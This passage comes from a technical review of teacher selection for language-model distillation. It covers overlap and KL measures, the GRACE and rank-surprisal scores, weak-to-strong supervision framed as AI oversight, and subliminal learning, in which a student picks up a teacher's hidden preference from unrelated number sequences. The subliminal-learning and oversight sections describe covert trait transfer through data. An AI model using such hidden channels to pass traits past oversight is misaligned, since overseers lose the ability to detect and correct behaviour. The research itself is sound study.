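| Entropy Shape Correlation | lower for successful teachers | rises in successful runs, soon levels off in others |
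| Coverage | higher for the successful teacher in one comparison | rises further in the successful run |
| Entropy gap | little evidence | narrowed with success for Li and colleagues, uninformative for Yang and colleagues |

Entropy Shape Correlation looks the most promising of these for use before training, because Yang and colleagues used its initial value to pick the best teacher for both of their students. Less agreement at the start meant a larger gain, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a measure of compatibility. All their candidate teachers shared the student's vocabulary, and the correlation might not stay useful for teachers that differ much more from the student.

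The overlap curves during training also depend on more than the two models. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained the same pairs with two losses and got different curves. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, overlap peaked early and collapsed with one loss but rose steadily with the other. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that overlap fell when the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information, and rose with the teacher that its method builds. These curves are useful for stopping a bad run early, but they are available only after one has chosen the teacher and run part of the training.

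### Competence and distance

Wei and colleagues put the two requirements into a single equation. Let J be a model's expected reward on a task, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let π* be an ideal policy, π_T the teacher and π_θ the student. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_T)\big] + \big[J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the teacher's shortfall in competence, which distillation can't change. The second is the gap between student and teacher, and the KL divergence limits it:

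$$\big|J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta)\big| \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)},$$

where H is the response length and the average runs over the student's text. The proof replaces the teacher's next-token distribution with the student's at one position at a time. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, each replacement changes the expected reward by at most half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds this quantity by the square root in the formula.

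The bound justifies minimising the KL but is far too loose to predict a score. For a response of 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.001 per token, the bound on the gap is 22, although the gap can never exceed 1. At this length, the bound is informative only when the KL per token is below about two millionths.

The main theorem concerns how fast a student learns from two different teachers. Wei and colleagues assume that each model describes every possible next token by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and computes the token's score as a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the student's weights θ, and the theorem looks at a single position. Each model's features have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another, and the student's features have a correlation of ρ with the corresponding features of the teacher. If the teacher's weights are ω, the first update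 moves the student in the direction

$$\rho\,\omega - \theta_0,$$

where θ₀ are the student's initial weights. The number of steps needed to reduce the loss by a given small amount is roughly inversely proportional to the squared length of this vector. Suppose ω has length 2, θ₀ has length 1 and they are at right angles. The squared length is then 4.24 for a teacher with ρ = 0.9 and 1.36 for one with ρ = 0.3, so the student learns about three times as fast from the more similar teacher.

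The theorem also assumes that the two teachers' weights have the same length and the same inner product with θ₀, and that this inner product isn't too large. The last condition excludes a teacher identical to the student, for which ρω − θ₀ is zero and training has no effect. The theorem therefore shows that similarity helps when the teacher has something new to teach, but not which teacher leads to the highest final accuracy. Real training also changes the features, not just the last set of weights.

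A companion theorem covers two teachers with the same features but weights of different lengths. The teacher with longer weights is more confident and produces the larger first update. Wei and colleagues conclude that the more similar teacher is preferable when the candidates are equally confident, and the more confident teacher is preferable when they are equally similar.

### Choosing a teacher for every token

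The experiments tested this by letting the teacher change within a response. At each position, two teachers are scored, and the scores determine which one supplies the probabilities or how to mix the probabilities from both. One score is the teacher's confidence, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. Another is its closeness to the student, measured by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two models' probabilities and runs from 0 to 1.

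In the first task, Qwen3-4B had to solve a mathematics problem and write a GPU program in the same response. Each teacher specialised in one of these skills. The second task required only the program, and a general reasoning model replaced the mathematics teacher.

| Training | Both parts right, within 16 attempts | Program right, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Better of the two single teachers | 20.1% | 6.1% |
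| One teacher for each section | 20.9% | 9.1% |
| More confident teacher | 19.1% | 22.4% |
| Closer teacher | 29.3% | 14.3% |

Choosing a teacher for each token clearly helped, but the better rule differed by task. Choosing the teacher closest to the student worked better in the first task, while choosing the more confident teacher worked better in the second. Wei and colleagues say their theory explains this. In the first task, the teachers were essentially fine-tuned versions of the student, so closeness was informative. In the second, neither teacher came from the student's family, so both were about equally distant from the student.

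That explanation doesn't fit the models the researchers used. The programming specialist, Dr.Kernel-8B, was a teacher in both tasks. The general reasoning model in the second task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, belongs to the student's own family. They also tried several mixing settings and two versions of the loss for their method, so it had more chances to do well than the single-teacher runs.

A third task, ordinary programming, showed only tiny differences. With 64 attempts per problem, choosing by feature similarity gave a solve rate of 94.1% on one benchmark, compared with 93.8% for a single teacher. With one attempt, it did slightly worse than the single teacher.

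### Scoring the start of a response

Zhao and colleagues used compatibility to choose responses instead of teachers. They had the student write the first 128 tokens of each response and measured the overlap ratio on this prefix. They then continued only the responses with the highest overlap, keeping at least one per prompt, and discarded the rest before training.

When OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B was trained with a further-trained version of itself as the teacher, discarding half the responses raised the average score from 59.4 to 64.2 and cut training time by 38%. Discarding half at random gave 58.4, as did keeping the responses with the highest KL. In tests on another pair, prefixes of 64 to 256 tokens worked about equally well, but 32 tokens were too few.

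High overlap is a more useful guide for choosing responses than for choosing teachers, probably because the teacher stays the same, so all the responses offer the same new knowledge and differ only in how well the teacher can follow them. The gains vary, though. With R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, discarding half the responses saved time but barely changed the score. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, it raised the student's score after distillation from 30.7 to 33.0, which is still only about three points above its score before distillation, because selecting better responses can't make up for a teacher with little to add.

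### Repairs for a mismatch

The most direct way to fix poor compatibility is to train the student on the teacher's text first. Li and colleagues collected 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, removed unfinished and repetitive ones, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the rest. On-policy distillation from the same teacher then worked much better than without this preparation, and the advantage lasted throughout training. The overlap ratio started higher, and the entropy gap was smaller. The prepared student also received much more training in total, so higher compatibility may not be the only reason it did better.

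The overlap-token advantage was misleading in this experiment. It was sometimes as good for the unprepared student as for the prepared one, or better, because it excludes tokens the models don't share. The problem was visible in the proportion of probability on the shared tokens.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the preparation helps because training on the teacher's text directly raises the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens, even those the student would almost never sample. They also tried switching to forward KL during distillation wherever the student's coverage is low or it greatly underestimates the probability of the teacher's tokens. This improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming.

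Changing the prompt format alone can improve the match between student and teacher. The teacher JustRL-1.5B had been trained on prompts that end with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. When Li and colleagues switched to this format for the same problems, the overlap ratio started higher and R1-Distill-1.5B closed about 85% of the gap to its teacher instead of 80%. An overlap ratio measured with one prompt format may therefore not hold for another.

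Using the teacher's own training problems also helped, but this time the overlap ratio was lower throughout, with the student putting more probability on fewer shared tokens. The student's entropy also fell sharply, which can leave it with too little variety to keep learning, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the paper that introduced Informativeness, limits extreme advantages instead. Cutting them off at fixed bounds raised the average score with the strongest teacher from 26.7 to 28.1. Compressing them with a logarithm raised the average score with the smaller GRPO teacher from 28.1 to 30.4 but made no real difference with the strongest one.

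Shorter responses can help because the match between teacher and student gets worse as a response goes on. Li and colleagues cut off long student responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. In training, maximum lengths of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With 10,000 or 15,000, the overlap ratio eventually collapsed, and at 15,000 the problem started at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning.

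## Studies that rank many teachers before training

Experiments that swap one teacher for another usually compare too few teachers to show that a measurement can predict the outcome. Ranking studies compare more. Researchers first compute a score from a small sample of each teacher's text. They then train a separate copy of the student on each teacher's full text, and compare the order of the scores with the order of the trained students' performance. Nearly all of these studies concern off-policy distillation, where researchers can store a teacher's text and reuse it for every student.

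The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. If n teachers each have a rank by score and a rank by the trained student's accuracy, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of teacher i, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Papers often report only its absolute value, because lower is better for some scores. Teacher-student regret is the accuracy lost by using the teacher that the score selects instead of the best one, so it depends only on the top choice.

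Suppose five teachers produce students with accuracies of 52%, 50%, 45%, 40% and 30%. A score that swaps the first two has a correlation of 0.9 and a regret of 2 points. A score that puts the best teacher first and the other four in reverse order has a correlation of 0 and no regret. Regret matters more to someone who needs a single teacher, but it depends on one choice, so luck affects it more.

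### Building a score from gradients

Panigrahi and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. Their 15 teachers came from the LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Phi families and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each teacher wrote solutions at eight temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. The students were small base models. LLaMA 1B, OLMo 1B and Gemma 2B were used for GSM8K, and LLaMA 3B for MATH, a harder set of problems. Each student trained on 16 responses per problem, whether or not they were correct. Keeping only the correct responses made the students slightly worse. Computing the scores took much less text, four responses to each of 512 problems.

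GRACE, the score the researchers propose, uses the student's gradient on each response, which describes how the student's parameters would have to change to make that response more probable. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so they compress it to 512 numbers with a random projection. They also average it over the response's tokens and multiply it by the logarithm of the response's length, because averaged gradients shrink as responses get longer. The result is a vector, h.

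The simplest score, G-Norm, is the average squared length of h. A low value means the student can learn the text with small changes, but G-Norm does not measure the direction of those changes. When the researchers raised a teacher's temperature, G-Norm tended to rise steadily, whereas the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. Across a given teacher's temperatures, G-Norm's correlation with accuracy was −0.53, so it was usually misleading.

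G-Vendi, an earlier score for choosing training data, measures only direction. One scales every gradient to length 1, finds the perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary, and computes the share λⱼ of the total that lies along each. G-Vendi is the entropy of these shares,

$$-\sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j,$$

and is high when the responses push the student in many different directions. So does nonsense, unfortunately. When the untrained student served as its own teacher, G-Vendi was 5.93, higher than for any real teacher and close to the maximum of log 512 ≈ 6.24, although that student reached only 4%.

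GRACE combines the two. The researchers divide the problems into ten parts. For each gradient h in one part, they compute the directions uⱼ and shares λⱼ from the other nine parts. The score is the average over all gradients of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(u_j \cdot h)^2}{\lambda_j + \nu/d},$$

where d is 512 and ν is a constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. A large gradient raises GRACE most when it lies in a direction that the other problems rarely use, since the denominator is then small.

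Take two directions, with 90% of the gradients along the first and 10% along the second, and ignore ν. If every gradient has a squared length of 1, GRACE is 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. Now let the common gradients have a squared length of 0.67 and the rare ones 4. G-Norm is still 1 and G-Vendi is also unchanged, but GRACE rises to 0.6/0.9 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.67. The second teacher's text demands big changes that few other examples support, and neither of the simpler scores can detect this. (With gradients of equal length, GRACE would be 2 for any division between the two directions, so it doesn't reward diversity as such.)

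### Results for 120 teacher settings

These are the rank correlations with the students' accuracy, with the regret in percentage points in brackets:

| Student and task | GRACE | G-Norm | G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B, GSM8K | 0.86 (0.3) | 0.55 (4.9) | 0.44 (14.5) |
| OLMo 1B, GSM8K | 0.74 (0.1) | 0.41 (9.1) | 0.48 (8.2) |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 0.89 (0.1) | 0.69 (5.0) | 0.53 (13.4) |
| LLaMA 3B, MATH | 0.88 (3.9) | 0.89 (3.9) | 0.74 (12.4) |

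The paper gives inconsistent G-Norm results for LLaMA 1B. The main text and one table give the figures above, but two figure captions give 0.53 and 10.8. GRACE does far better than G-Norm on GSM8K with either set of figures. G-Norm did just as well on MATH, so GRACE's added complexity isn't always justified.

Two predictors that take less compute did worse for LLaMA 1B. The student's loss on the teacher's text before training had a correlation of 0.44 and a regret of 5.4 points, and the teacher's accuracy had a correlation of 0.11 and a regret of 7.7 points.

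LLaMA 1B learned more from a Qwen model than from any LLaMA teacher, so choosing a teacher from the student's own family would also have failed. Part of the reason may be that Qwen models spell out their calculations in more detail, as Panigrahi and colleagues observed, which could plausibly help a small student. Qwen2.5-3B's solutions averaged 290 tokens, compared with 222 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 140 for the two larger Gemma models, but length alone was a poor predictor of how well a teacher worked.

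GRACE can also help to set the temperature. The temperatures chosen with GRACE for two Qwen teachers were 0.9 and 0.5, and the best values were 0.8 and 0.4. Computing GRACE takes about ten minutes per candidate on one GPU, plus the time to generate the sample.

The high correlation depends partly on how the student is tested. The figures above use average accuracy over 16 sampled answers. When accuracy was measured on the student's single most likely answer instead, the correlation for LLaMA 1B fell to 0.70 and the regret rose to 2.4 points.

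It isn't clear why GRACE works. The proof behind it limits how much one update can depend on a single problem, which should limit how much worse the student's loss is on new problems. But the students' losses after training were almost unrelated to their accuracy, and GRACE predicted those losses poorly, with correlations of 0.23 or less. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the link between their theory and results.

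### What the student's loss reveals about KL

The loss result is indirect evidence about KL divergence as a predictor. If T is the teacher and S the student, the student's expected loss on the teacher's text is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{T}[\log S] = \mathbb{E}_{T}\!\left[\log \frac{T}{S}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[\log T] = D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, S) + H(T),$$

where H(T) is the teacher's entropy. The entropy is constant while a student trains on one teacher, but it differs between teachers. Suppose teacher A has a KL of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.2 per token, and teacher B has a KL of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.6. The student's loss is 0.7 on A's text and 0.8 on B's, so the loss favours A even though B is much closer to the student. Lowering a teacher's temperature reduces its entropy, which can lower the loss without bringing the two models closer.

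A correlation of 0.44 therefore shows that forward KL plus entropy is a weak predictor. Forward KL alone might predict better, and subtracting the teacher's own loss on the same text would test this. Panigrahi and colleagues did so only after training, when the correlation was again 0.44 for forward KL and 0.14 for reverse KL. These values come too late to help choose a teacher, but they show that a student can end up close to its teacher without becoming accurate.

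### Where GRACE fails

A teacher could get a good GRACE score by repeating itself, because the student's gradients shrink with every repetition. Repetitive text similarly made measures of agreement in on-policy distillation misleadingly high. Panigrahi and colleagues expect such text to be rare among good teachers and easy to filter out.

GRACE was also a weaker predictor outside mathematics. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its correlation with LLaMA 1B's accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.82 for the teacher's own accuracy. Students of a small Gemma teacher scored 56.4% and students of Qwen's mathematics models 41.0%, although the Gemma teacher's GRACE score was about ten times worse. Perhaps the teacher's accuracy matters more here because an ARC response can be little more than the answer, so when the answer is wrong the student has little else to learn from. Choosing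 a teacher by GRACE still gave the lowest regret, 1.5 points compared with 2.4 for choosing the most accurate teacher.

Each of these teachers wrote solutions that averaged fewer than 800 tokens. Current reasoning models often write many thousands, and GRACE does worse with these models.

### Long reasoning and the rank-surprisal ratio

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on long solutions from 11 reasoning models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The correlation between GRACE and the students' accuracy on competition mathematics averaged 0.59, but was only 0.25 for the largest student.

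Their alternative starts from the idea that good training text is unlikely under the student but not alien to it. For each token they record its surprisal, which is the student's negative log probability, and its rank among all the tokens the student could have written. The rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) of a response is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k},$$

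and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.11, so its ratio is 9.5. One with a probability of 0.001 and rank 60 has a ratio of 8.7. But if a token has a probability of 0.05 and is still the student's second choice, its ratio is 0.67. RSR therefore penalises text that is too familiar as well as text that is too strange, in line with the view that the best teachers are moderately similar to the student.

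RSR's average correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.59 for average rank alone and 0.49 for surprisal alone. Lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 cut RSR's correlation to 0.70, and RSR may do less well on teachers that were not used to choose the cap.

A bigger problem with reading this as a measure of compatibility is that the same teachers were good for nearly every student. The rank correlation between two students' results, calculated from the published scores, ranges from 0.69 to 0.96 and averages 0.85. Ranking the teachers by their results with a different student would have worked about as well as ranking them by RSR. A quality score based only on word frequencies, which doesn't involve the student, reached 0.65 and beat GRACE.

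Yang and colleagues also tested using RSR to choose among six teachers, with 200 responses from each. Its first choices had an average regret of 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for GRACE. However, the reported accuracies show that RSR chose Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students. This was also the most accurate teacher, so choosing by teacher accuracy, which they didn't test, would have given the same result.

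### Instruction following and reward

For instruction following, the quality of the text seems to matter more than the match with the student. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trained five small base models on responses from 20 teachers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student.

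Their compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) divides the average score r that a reward model gives the teacher's responses by a penalty for the student's loss L:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}.$$

With β = 3, responses with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 score 4, while responses with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1 score only 3. CAR's average correlation was 0.889, but reward alone reached 0.871, so the compatibility term added almost nothing. Reward's correlation was high partly because the benchmarks use GPT-4 models to pick the better response, and reward models predict similar preferences. The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of reward model, and was 0.57 with another one.

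The table compares scores that several of these studies tested. The last two columns are averages over five students.

| Score | GSM8K, LLaMA 1B | ARC, LLaMA 1B | Long reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Student's loss or perplexity | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| G-Norm | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.55 | not tested |
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.59 | not tested |
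| Best text-quality score | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.87 |

No row is high throughout. The student's loss is consistently mediocre, which makes it unlikely that the GSM8K result was a fluke.

### Conflicting comparisons

In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared nine teachers by training students only on questions that all nine had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers still didn't reliably produce the more accurate students, so copied wrong answers can't be the only reason strong teachers disappoint.

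They then collected correct answers from 30 teachers and compared several ways of choosing which ones to train on. Their own score estimates the size of the gradient without computing it:

$$(1 - \lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A\, d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q).$$

Here d_A and d_Q are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question, μ_A and μ_Q are the averages of its last-layer activations after scaling each to length 1, and λ balances the two terms. This makes it a cheap relative of G-Norm. The student trains on answers drawn at random from the lowest-scoring group for each question, and the researchers recompute the scores after each round. These are average results on six benchmarks:

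| Selection method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's perplexity | 12.1 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| RSR | 18.1 | 40.4 | 46.9 |
| GRACE | 21.0 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Estimated gradient size | 24.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 |

GRACE clearly beat RSR here, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues had found. The difference may be partly due to the students, which had already been through instruction training here but were base models in Yang and colleagues' study. Some baselines also did implausibly badly. After training on answers chosen by perplexity, the 7B student solved only 21% of GSM8K, compared with 89% for the best method. In such extreme conditions, a score may do well mainly by avoiding text that damages the student. Each new score also came out on top in the paper that introduced it, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

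In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the teacher whose opening tokens give the student the lowest average loss before training. This requires even less computation because it avoids generating complete solutions, which they consider the most computationally demanding part of GRACE. That demand is easy to overstate, since GRACE needs about 2,000 responses per teacher and RSR worked with 200. The proposal also conflicts with the long-reasoning results, where low loss over whole responses favoured teachers whose responses were merely familiar to the student. Loss on the opening could behave differently, since reasoning models usually begin by restating the problem, but it might then indicate little about the reasoning that follows.

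### Can the student finish the solution?

All of these scores measure how well the student predicts a teacher's text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead test whether the student can use that text. They give the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and have it write the rest, four times for each length. A solution's prefix recovery is the share of these 12 attempts that reach the right answer.

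On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. The researchers had picked half of the solutions specifically because the smallest student found them hard. It recovered 48% of those and the largest student recovered 85%, but this way of picking them made some of the gap inevitable.

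Students with lower recovery gained more from matching the teacher's probabilities. The researchers trained each student to minimise the reverse KL on a fixed set of solutions, with the next larger Qwen3 model as its teacher. On a test of olympiad problems, the smallest student gained 4.3 points and the 1.7B student gained 2.6, while the 4B student gained nothing and an 8B student lost one point. A student that can always finish a teacher's solutions may therefore have little room to improve by learning from that teacher.

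This evidence is weaker than the evidence for GRACE. Li and colleagues used one random seed, and they trained the two larger students by updating only a small set of added parameters, which alone could have reduced those students' gains. Each student also had a different teacher. Most importantly, they didn't use recovery to rank teachers. One could do so by computing recovery for several teachers' solutions to the same problems. An advantage over GRACE is that repetitive text wouldn't automatically score well.

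### Weak supervisors and different mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is smaller than the student and supplies only labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and tested the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Each supervisor first learned the task from correct labels, then labelled new examples for the student to train on. Before this training, the researchers measured how similar the two models' answers were using CAPA, which adjusts agreement for accuracy.

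The more similar the models were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85 over the 180 runs. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student can teach it more, and CAPA can't be high for two models with very different accuracies, so a large accuracy gap tends to produce both larger gains and lower similarity. With the gap held constant, a modest correlation of −0.35 remained. Similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains, compared with 72% of the total before the adjustment.

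A supervisor could help a student more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the student is right on 75% of questions and the supervisor on 80%. If the supervisor fails only where the student also fails, it can correct the student on 5% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, it can correct the student on 20%. It will also give wrong labels on another 15% of questions, which the student had right, so the student has to avoid learning those labels.

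To see where the gains came from, the researchers trained another copy of each student on correct labels. This shows how much the student could do with perfect supervision. These are average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
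| Questions that the supervisor or the last model got right | 89.2% |

The student trained on weak labels beat its supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy trained on correct labels got right, the student answered 71.9% correctly, apparently using knowledge it already had. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student answered 42.2% correctly, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The averages in the table imply that the first group contains about 10% of the questions and the second about 3%. Knowledge from the supervisor would then account for only about one percentage point of the student's final accuracy, and some of that could be ordinary variation between training runs.

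The weak-to-strong result seems to conflict with GRACE, which favours teachers whose text requires small changes in the student. But a weak supervisor supplies only labels, which are very simple to learn. The student can always produce them, so the new information they carry matters and the supervisor's style and way of reasoning don't. A teacher that writes full solutions must also be understandable, and a score that measures only how different it is from the student would favour some teachers the student can't follow. The weak-to-strong result is also a correlation. The paper points out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that with finished models.

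## Experiments that vary what two models share from pretraining

"The same family" can mean the same starting weights, training data, data order, size, architecture or tokenizer, and most families combine several of these. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in the reference experiments, for example, had the same developer but different sizes and tokenizers. When a reference or judge behaves differently towards its own family, we can't tell from the family alone which shared property is responsible. Researchers who pretrain their own models can find out by choosing what two models have in common. For example, two Pythia models of the same size but with different random seeds differ only in their starting weights and data order.

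### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. This is more useful for separating these properties than accuracy, which is a poor outcome because a student can learn mathematics from the content of a good solution whoever wrote it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time and the student more than 60%. Training on numbers from a copy without the instruction had no such effect.

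The researchers then paired teachers and students across GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o. Students reliably picked up a preference only from a teacher of the same model, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other. According to an OpenAI developer whose interview the paper cites, these two have the same initialization, while the mini and nano versions do not. If the numbers had a hidden meaning that any model could learn, the preference should have passed between the other pairs too.

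Cloud and colleagues also prove that a shared starting point is enough for some transfer. Suppose teacher and student both begin with the same parameters, and further training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T, where J lists how much each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

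$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where η is the size of the step. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction whatever the input is, unless the teacher's training left its outputs on that input unchanged.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Its preference for owls depends on the second, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of both. Raising the second parameter by 1 produces a teacher that prefers owls more strongly and writes numbers that are higher by 1. Training a student to imitate these numbers raises both of its parameters, so its preference for owls also increases. If a different model's numbers depended on the first parameter minus the second, training it to imitate the same numbers would lower its second parameter and weaken its preference.

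The theorem shows that starting from the same parameters is sufficient, but not whether it is necessary. It applies to the parameters that teacher and student have when the experiment begins, which for language models are the pretrained weights. It therefore doesn't cover two models that had the same random weights before pretraining but have different weights after it.

### Separating starting weights from data

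In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many of their experiments on Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some of which share starting weights or data order. To make a teacher, they trained a model on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", always completed with the same animal. The teacher then generated number sequences, and a student was trained on 10,000 of them. They measured the probability that the student gave to the animal's name after similar sentences not used to train the teacher. Each student has a control, trained the same way on numbers from the teacher's unmodified base model.

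Most training settings produce little transfer between different models, so averaging over them could hide a real effect. For each pair of base models, the researchers tried at least 240 combinations of teacher and student settings, took the highest-scoring control, and counted the runs that beat it. To estimate how many would beat it by chance, they reassigned the label "control" at random among runs with the same pair and student settings, counted again, and repeated this 20,000 times.

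| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
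| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Less closely related** | | |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Every count was far above chance. Among Pythia models with different starting weights and data orders, 5,010 runs beat every control, while 95% of the random reassignments produced 586 or fewer such runs. Subliminal learning therefore does not require shared starting weights, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues concluded.

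The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cloud and colleagues made five runs for each pair of GPT models and found no reliable effect between most different models. Tang and colleagues searched hundreds of settings for any effect. Between Pythia models that shared only their corpus and design, the successful runs had a median gain of 0.8 points, which five runs would almost certainly miss. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to appear after long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

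Changing only the data order cut the median gain from 35.3 points (first row) to 6.0 (second row). Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and software, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. The number of GPUs affects the order in which the hardware adds up gradients, and the resulting rounding differences can accumulate. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Matching the training recipe is therefore a poor substitute for sharing the finished weights, as the "same model" pairs do.

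Starting weights still made some difference in Pythia. With the student's settings held constant, pairs with the same starting weights transferred a preference for dogs more strongly than pairs that also differed in starting weights, by 6.8 points on average. A shared data order alone made no significant difference to the average. (The percentages in the table are less comparable, because dogs, the easiest preference to transfer, account for 55% of the runs in the second Pythia row and 25% in the fourth.)

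The order was different in OLMo, where a shared corpus led to more successful runs than shared starting weights, but none of the differences between the three mismatched conditions was statistically significant. The same-model condition was again clearly ahead of both conditions with different corpora. Its lead over the same-corpus pairs had a p-value of 0.10, the lowest the test could give with three pairs on each side.

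Published models can be mislabeled. The PolyPythia suite includes three models described as having the same data order as Pythia-160M but different starting weights. Tang and colleagues compared early checkpoints and found that all three had exactly the same weights as Pythia-160M after the first step, so they had to train replacements for the third row of the table.

### Transfer through probabilities

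The same-model advantage disappears in on-policy distillation. In these experiments, the teachers learned their preference for an animal from about 8,000 invented documents that mention in passing, for example, how popular bears are. The students continued ordinary text, and the researchers excluded any continuation that mentioned the target animal or a related word. The loss was the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.

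Across ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters, every student had a stronger preference than its control. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The pairs included Pythia models of several sizes, an OLMo model, and models from Qwen's 2.5 and 3 generations. In the four pairs where the preference did not pass, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base. In five of those 13, the other model had a weaker preference than the teacher made from the student's base.

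Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities show the preference directly. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher gives "bear" a raised probability at many positions, and the student learns to match it. Tang and colleagues tested this with a loss that covered only the teacher's ten most probable tokens. When they removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't stop, while transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. For that pair, at least, the effect seems to be mostly ordinary imitation of a few words, which requires the models to share a vocabulary but not an origin.

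Again, the strength of the teacher's preference did not fully predict how much of it the student acquired. Documents that mentioned bears near the beginning produced teachers about as biased as documents that mentioned them near the end, but the students of the first group of teachers acquired much less of the preference.

### Swapping teacher and student

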